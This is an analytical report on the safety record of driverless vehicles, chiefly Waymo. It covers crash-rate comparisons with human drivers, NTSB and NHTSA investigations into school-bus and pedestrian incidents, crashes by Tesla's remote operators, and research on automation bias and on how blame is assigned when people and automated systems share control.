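Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A carefully driven car can avoid hitting others, but it can do less to prevent a distracted driver from hitting it from behind.

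Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. At 56.7 million miles, they added the breakdown by crash type and found the largest reduction at intersections. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80 percent since the 7.1-million-mile study, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

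Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports the results, as does *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which gives reductions of 88 percent for property damage claims and 92 percent for bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

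### What independent researchers found

The IIHS study is the most useful outside check because IIHS has no stake in Waymo's success. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Only 22 percent met that standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo vehicles operating without a driver.

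Those vehicles had driven about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a 68 percent reduction. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's 64 crashes, the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers compared Waymo crashes that should have been reported with human crashes that were reported, so the human rate is probably too low and the true reduction is probably larger than 68 percent.

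This is about twice IIHS's 2020 estimate of one third. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that avoiding perception errors is only part of Waymo's advantage. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which fits the industry group's argument about obeying the law.

The IIHS results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo's own comparison, in contrast, shows the largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS covered an earlier period and counted minor crashes as well as injury crashes, and police in some cities may record fewer of human drivers' minor crashes than police in others. These differences could explain much of the gap, but neither organization has shown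 that they do.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The study used a language model to classify the same federal reports, up to August 2026, by crash type and compared them with human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share), as did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). This method can't show which group crashes more often, but the results agree with Waymo's figures by crash type.

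In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them, while for human drivers the ratio is one to one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, reports that Waymo's rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent lower. The lower rate of being hit is the best evidence against the possibility that the ratio arises because automated vehicles brake abruptly and cause others to hit them.

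Jang also found that the companies, which write the descriptions in the federal reports themselves, often leave out important facts. The language model labeled 18 percent of the crashes in which an airbag deployed as not worth reporting to the police, because the description never mentioned the airbag. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of descriptions, so they may have excluded some crashes that belonged in their count. But they would have had to miss about two Waymo crashes for every one they counted to erase the whole difference.

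The results of an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding seem to conflict with this. They matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. The automated group was less likely to have accidents in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and almost twice as likely when turning. The data mix Level 2 cars with driverless ones, so they are weak evidence about today's robotaxis, but a company whose vans will work at dusk should still test them in those conditions.

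### Objections and replies

**Many of the cars are empty** because they are between rides, so a crash can't injure anyone aboard. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, and that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is aboard, show a similar reduction. The airbag figure is good evidence against the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the result. A parcel company also benefits from vans without drivers, because there is no driver to be injured in a crash.

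The average human crash rate is a low standard because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it uses this rate because it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and because nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. The average is a reasonable benchmark for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis. For a delivery company replacing trained, sober couriers, a better benchmark is its own drivers' record, which may be much better than the average.

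**The comparison covers only selected roads.** Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways and contains almost no snow. Waymo matches areas, not individual trips, so Quartz overstates the match when it describes the human drivers as traveling "identical routes". Someone who wants to run vans in Minnesota in January can't assume the same advantage.

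Cheap automated travel could add traffic. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80 percent before injury crashes increased. The threshold is actually higher, because if each mile has 82 percent fewer injury crashes, mileage would have to grow to about 5.6 times its former level.

Applying Waymo's crash rate to other Level 4 systems would be a more serious mistake, because they can crash far more often. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only six of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person. At that rate, a van driving 50 miles a day would crash about once a week.

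### Tesla's robotaxis and driverless trucks

None of these studies gives a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis, with or without an employee on board. Tesla started the service in June 2025, after the period that IIHS examined. IIHS also says that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so crash rates for other companies can't be calculated. It identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, and ten involving Zoox.

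A fair comparison for Tesla needs separate mileage for trips with and without an employee on board, because the employee may prevent crashes. Suppose a company has ten crashes in a million miles with an employee and two in 50,000 miles without one. The combined rate is 11 per million miles, but the rate for the driverless trips is 40. Even so, two crashes are too few to show that removing the employee made the service more dangerous, because the true driverless rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 145 per million miles.

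Death rates are also hard to measure for driverless trucks. A million miles without a death would rule out only rates above three deaths per million miles, about 275 times the national average for all vehicles. Waymo's results can't substitute for truck data because they exclude freeways, where these trucks mostly operate. A truck developer therefore has to rely more on simulation, track tests and common minor events, such as hard braking, than a robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of miles does.

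### Different kinds of error

People mostly crash because of temporary lapses. A driver who can see a red light may still run it because they are looking at a phone, drunk, tired or in a hurry. One driver's lapse doesn't make other drivers more likely to have the same lapse at the same moment.

An automated system doesn't drive drunk or text, but it may misread a scene that most people would understand at a glance, such as wet concrete or a street where the traffic lights have lost power. Every vehicle with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, as with Waymo's violations around school buses. If a situation that triggers such a mistake occurs once in a million miles, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years. Waymo's fleet, which the company reported in February 2026 was driving four million miles a week, would meet it about four times a week.

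A company can correct a fault in every vehicle with one software update, which isn't possible with human drivers, but an update can also introduce a fault in every vehicle at once. Updates and shared faults weaken the statistics, because the 275-million-mile calculation assumes a constant rate and independent events. Miles driven with last year's software are only indirect evidence of how safe today's software is.

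Waymo's totals combine every version of its driving system that it has used without a driver. The company says that studies of automatic braking do the same, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyze. The second argument was stronger when Waymo had fewer miles. Between its March and June 2026 updates, it added 50.7 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The improvement could be chance, but a sudden doubling of the rate would probably have been visible within the quarter.

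### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its first findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the report, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the curb with minor injuries.

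According to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), Waymo said that the car had slowed to about 6 mph by the time it hit her, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car's quick reaction probably prevented a worse injury.

It is harder to judge whether the car should have been going 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 meters) earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph (√(17² − 6²) = 15.9). A car going 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just before reaching the girl. This estimate relies on Waymo's figure of 6 mph, and she might have been a step farther on by then. But it suggests that the 2 mph difference mattered, and a model that starts the human driver at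 17 mph leaves that difference out.

NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the collision. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that the agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, and how it behaved after the impact. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. Children do this often enough that a car should expect it outside a school, though it may matter for legal fault.

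After the collision, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

This crash is presumably one of the seven in Waymo's statistics that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. That total is good evidence that Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians overall, but it doesn't show whether they drive slowly enough past schools. If they drive too fast there, the problem affects the whole fleet, because every car uses the same setting. NHTSA's investigation covers a system installed in about 3,067 vehicles.

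### Sidewalk robots, drones and couriers

Sidewalk robots have injured people, including an employee at Arizona State University who was hit by a Starship robot in September 2024. Drones have crashed too, including two of Amazon's that flew into the same crane in Arizona in October 2025. Individual cases like these don't show how often such accidents happen.

The evidence described here is not enough to calculate an injury rate for sidewalk robots or delivery drones. For sidewalk robots, a rate requires a full count of injuries and either the distance traveled or the number of deliveries. Starship's 10 million deliveries would be a good denominator, but a full injury count is harder to get because someone with a bruised ankle may never tell the company. The federal reports used in the Waymo studies don't provide that count because they cover motor vehicles.

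Baemin's robots have driven a little over 40,000 km autonomously. Even if they had injured nobody in that distance, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury every 13,000 km. At 7,000 km a month, that would mean one injury about every two months.

The human rates above cover all drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate for couriers. Many couriers ride scooters or bicycles, hurry between orders and work in the rain. A platform could calculate a courier crash rate from its own records by counting injuries to both couriers and other people, then dividing by the distance its couriers traveled on the job.

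Counting injuries to both couriers and pedestrians matters because a scooter courier who crashes is often the person most badly hurt. A 20 kg robot moving at walking pace has no rider to injure and probably hits people less hard than a scooter does, but it spends its whole trip among pedestrians. Replacing couriers with robots could therefore reduce total injuries while moving some of them from the road to the sidewalk. In that case, a company that counted only injured pedestrians would wrongly conclude that the robots had made deliveries less safe.

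## Errors that people and automated systems make together

Crash rates measure a whole operation, including the people who help the vehicles, so they can't show whether a mistake began with the software, with a person or in the exchange between them. They also leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen cases by January in which Waymo's cars failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said none had involved a collision.

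### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on its side, were out. A vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

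An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance center the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

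The car had correctly stopped, but the agent's answer led it to drive on. The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No". The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the agent may have misread it. The agent may also have seen other traffic moving, or looked at the video between flashes of the bus's lights. The agent was in Michigan, so the slower connection to Waymo's Philippine centers can't explain the mistake, and moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented it.

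The software also contributed to the error. It didn't settle the question itself, on a clear morning with two stop arms out, and it didn't reject the wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The case shows that the software's check on human advice can fail where a child might be crossing, though one failure doesn't show how often the check works.

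The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates what the NTSB has concluded. The agency is still investigating the probable cause.

### The software fault and the recall

Waymo's cars had a different problem with school buses in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces it to a software release of August 20 that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

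Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, 2025. That day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of the Atlanta case (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations resulting from the fault.

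Waymo filed the recall in December. It told Reuters that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The January case happened eight weeks after the correction, but the correction could hardly have prevented it. The new software is meant to keep a car still for a bus with active signals, even if the car seems to be in the way, but that doesn't help when a person tells the car that the signals are off.

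### Most incidents came after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Some may have involved wrong answers from agents, as in January, and others may have resulted from software faults. The Austin district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

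Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this reply and notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

Waymo and NHTSA could both be right if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. A lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone catching the car. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depend on witnesses.

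NHTSA's finding doesn't show that the fix did nothing. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks. If Waymo's cars drove two million miles a week during those weeks and four million a week during the roughly 35 school weeks since, then about 89 percent of the incidents would have come after the fix even if the rate per mile had stayed the same. A lower share, even if still a majority, would mean that the rate had fallen. But the behavior continued after the recall that Waymo filed to end it.

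In his January statement, Peña said Waymo was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman's rough estimate, made early in 2026, is that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying the law around school buses. Austin's school buses record thousands of violations a year, mostly by people, but people also drive past far more buses. Neither claim has much support until someone publishes how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, which is needed for a fair comparison. NHTSA asked for that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with video of any remote assistance session involved.

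### The Uber crash of 2018

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a person and an automated system can fail at the same moment because each was supposed to back up the other. On the night of March 18, a test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk.

According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 meters away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time it changed the label. It had no way to recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid stopping for false alarms. Uber had also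 disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

Uber relied on the safety driver to cover these gaps. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The National Transportation Safety Board gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, but it also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. Cameras in the cabin could have shown whether drivers were watching the road, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

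In Austin the software acted correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer, whereas in Tempe the software was wrong for more than five seconds and the person didn't notice. Both companies relied on a check they had not tested well enough. A delivery company that puts a safety driver in a van should test that check from the first day.

### Crashes under remote driving

Federal reports also confirm that remote operators have crashed Tesla robotaxis. Tesla has now released the crash accounts it used to redact. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, both with a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a temporary construction barricade. ArenaEV gives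 the speeds as 8 and 9 mph.

A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. According to Tesla's report, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car was stopped on a dead-end road and entered "a grassy slope" while someone was helping it remotely. It then hit a tree stump. By October, two more filings had brought the total to five (Lambert, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, 2026).

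The data contain only crashes, so they leave out any remote takeovers that went well. That is why every takeover in them ended in a collision, as Lambert points out. Five crashes would be a terrible record in 500 takeovers but might be acceptable in 50,000, and Tesla didn't tell Senator Markey how often its staff take over.

Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving probably kept these crashes minor, since the two known speeds are just below it. Remote operators take over when a car is in an awkward spot, often close to curbs, fences and barriers, and they have to judge distances from a screen. A limit nearer walking pace would give them more time to stop. Remote driving accounts for only some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. Most of the first 17 for which Tesla released its accounts were not the automated system's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi'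 crashes*.

### How advice can cause most of the errors

Suppose a fleet refers a small share of situations to remote assistants and handles the rest itself. A simple model of its errors needs four numbers:

- q is the share of situations that the vehicle refers to a person.
- e1 is the software's error rate in the situations it handles alone.
- e2 is the share of a person's answers that are wrong.
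- v is the share of wrong answers that the vehicle rejects.

The total error rate is then:

total error = (1 − q) × e1 + q × e2 × (1 − v)

Suppose that a vehicle refers 1 percent of situations to human assistants, and that its software makes one error in every 100,000 situations it handles alone. Suppose also that the assistants answer one question in 200 wrongly, and that the vehicle rejects half of the wrong answers. In a million situations, the software makes 9.9 errors alone. The assistants answer 10,000 questions and get 50 wrong, and the vehicle acts on 25 of those wrong answers. Wrong advice therefore causes 25 of the 34.9 errors, or about 72 percent, although people are involved in only 1 percent of the situations.

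The table shows what happens when one of these invented numbers changes.

| Change | Software errors per million | Errors from advice per million | Total | Share from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 25 | 34.9 | 72% |
| Software makes half as many errors | 5.0 | 25 | 30.0 | 83% |
| Vehicle rejects no wrong answers | 9.9 | 50 | 59.9 | 83% |
| Vehicle rejects 90 percent of wrong answers | 9.9 | 5 | 14.9 | 34% |
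| Vehicle refers half as many situations | 10.0 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 56% |

In this example, halving the software's error rate cuts total errors by 14 percent, while rejecting 90 percent of wrong answers cuts them by 57 percent. The last row is too optimistic because it assumes the software handles the extra situations as well as it handles easy ones.

Whether a vehicle should ask for advice depends on how often its software would be wrong alone in the situations it refers, not on the share of errors that come from advice. With these numbers, asking leads to an error once in 400 referrals. If the software would otherwise be wrong once in 20, asking reduces the fleet's total errors almost fifteenfold. If it would be wrong only once in 1,000, asking raises them by 75 percent. Waymo says that its cars sometimes ask even when they could proceed confidently. Asking in those cases is safe if the answer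 can only make the car more cautious, but it adds a risk if the answer can also set a stopped car moving.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene, so q is unknown. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it measures how often its agents answer correctly, but it gave no error rate. To find v, a company would have to send its vehicles wrong answers on purpose and count how many they reject. Waymo says it checks before every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but it gives no figures for this either. The model is also crude because it treats a delayed parcel and a child in danger as the same kind of error.

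### Why people accept wrong suggestions

A person who checks a computer's suggestion is less independent than the model implies. People tend to follow an automated aid instead of looking at the evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students working without one. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, about 65 percent followed it, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

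Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists categorized 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent.

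Remote assistants do a different job, so these percentages don't apply to them. But the arrangement is similar when a vehicle proposes a plan and a person approves it, as at Motional and May Mobility. An assistant who has approved hundreds of good plans may not check the next one carefully.

Automation bias is a less obvious explanation for the Austin case, because the car's question didn't suggest an answer or, if anything, suggested "yes" by mentioning a school bus. The software seems instead to have relied too much on the person. The two kinds of reliance can also combine. An assistant who knows that the vehicle checks every answer may take less care, while the vehicle's designers may accept a weaker check because a trained person has answered.

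### Who gets the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers worried that the public and juries would react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

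In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that participants blamed mainly the driver, even though they recognized that automation had made it harder for the driver to prevent the crash.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), however, compared a car driving itself with a person driving an ordinary car, and found that participants blamed the automated car more, even in situations that were harder for it. This is compatible with the earlier results, since a machine seems to get a lot of blame when it drives alone and less when a person could have stepped in. All three studies used hypothetical cases, and none asked about a remote assistant.

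The Uber case fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She deserved some blame because she had been watching a show at work, but Uber had chosen the one-second delay and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

This matters for safety because investigators can easily stop once they have found a person to blame. In the Austin case, the agent did answer wrongly, but investigators who stop there would have that agent retrained without asking why a single word was enough to send a car past a school bus.

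### Testing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to improve the questions that the vehicle sends to the assistant. It could send separate questions about whether the red lights are flashing and whether the stop arm is out, instead of one about whether this is "a school bus with active signals", and it could accept "I can't tell" as an answer. When the vehicle already has a plan, the assistant could answer before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the design made them think before accepting one, but they liked these designs least. Assistants might also dislike them, and each request would take a little longer.

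A second assistant may miss the same mistakes as the first because both look at the same video. If each answers wrongly once in 200 requests and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 40,000. But if glare or a confusing question causes half of the mistakes, it will probably mislead both of them, and both will be wrong about once in 400. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulator followed bad automated advice just as often as people working alone. The second assistant should at least not see the first one's answer. A company could reserve this check for answers that would set a stopped vehicle moving near a school bus, a railroad crossing or a red light. If those were 2 percent of requests, the check would add about 2 percent to the workload.

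The vehicle's veto is the most promising remedy in the illustrative model, but it is hard to build because the vehicle requests help when it is uncertain. It could still apply a stricter standard for moving than for staying put. A car that detects any sign of an extended stop arm could wait until it detects the arm folding back, whatever the assistant says. It would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus with a broken arm until someone comes, but that delay seems worth accepting for a parcel van. To measure how often the vehicle rejects wrong answers, the company can replay recorded scenes with deliberately wrong answers. If the vehicle rejects 200 out of 400, the true rejection rate is probably between 45 and 55 percent, provided the scenes are typical.

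Companies can measure all of this by logging every answer. A useful entry contains the question, the video the assistant saw, the answer, how long the answer took, and whether the vehicle acted on it. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora told Markey that they record sessions. Tesla audits some of them every week, but a small audit can miss a serious problem. If assistants are wrong once in 200 answers, a random sample of 200 will contain no mistakes about 37 percent of the time. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate reasonably well.

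How a company uses its logs also affects what it learns. In another study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. Waymo holds its agents strictly accountable, removing them from live work immediately after a mistake and retraining them. That protects the next vehicle, but it could discourage agents from reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Waymo also judges its agents on how long they take, which could encourage them to answer before they are sure. Interiano describes a gentler policy on errors at Aurora, which investigates how an error arose, changes its tools if necessary, and forbids retaliation against staff who report safety concerns.

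Until a company fixes a fault, it can keep its vehicles out of situations where the fault occurs. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid school buses. Waymo would have lost some business by avoiding the buses, because robotaxi passengers want to travel when schools open. A delivery company could avoid them more easily, because most parcels can wait until the buses have finished their rounds.
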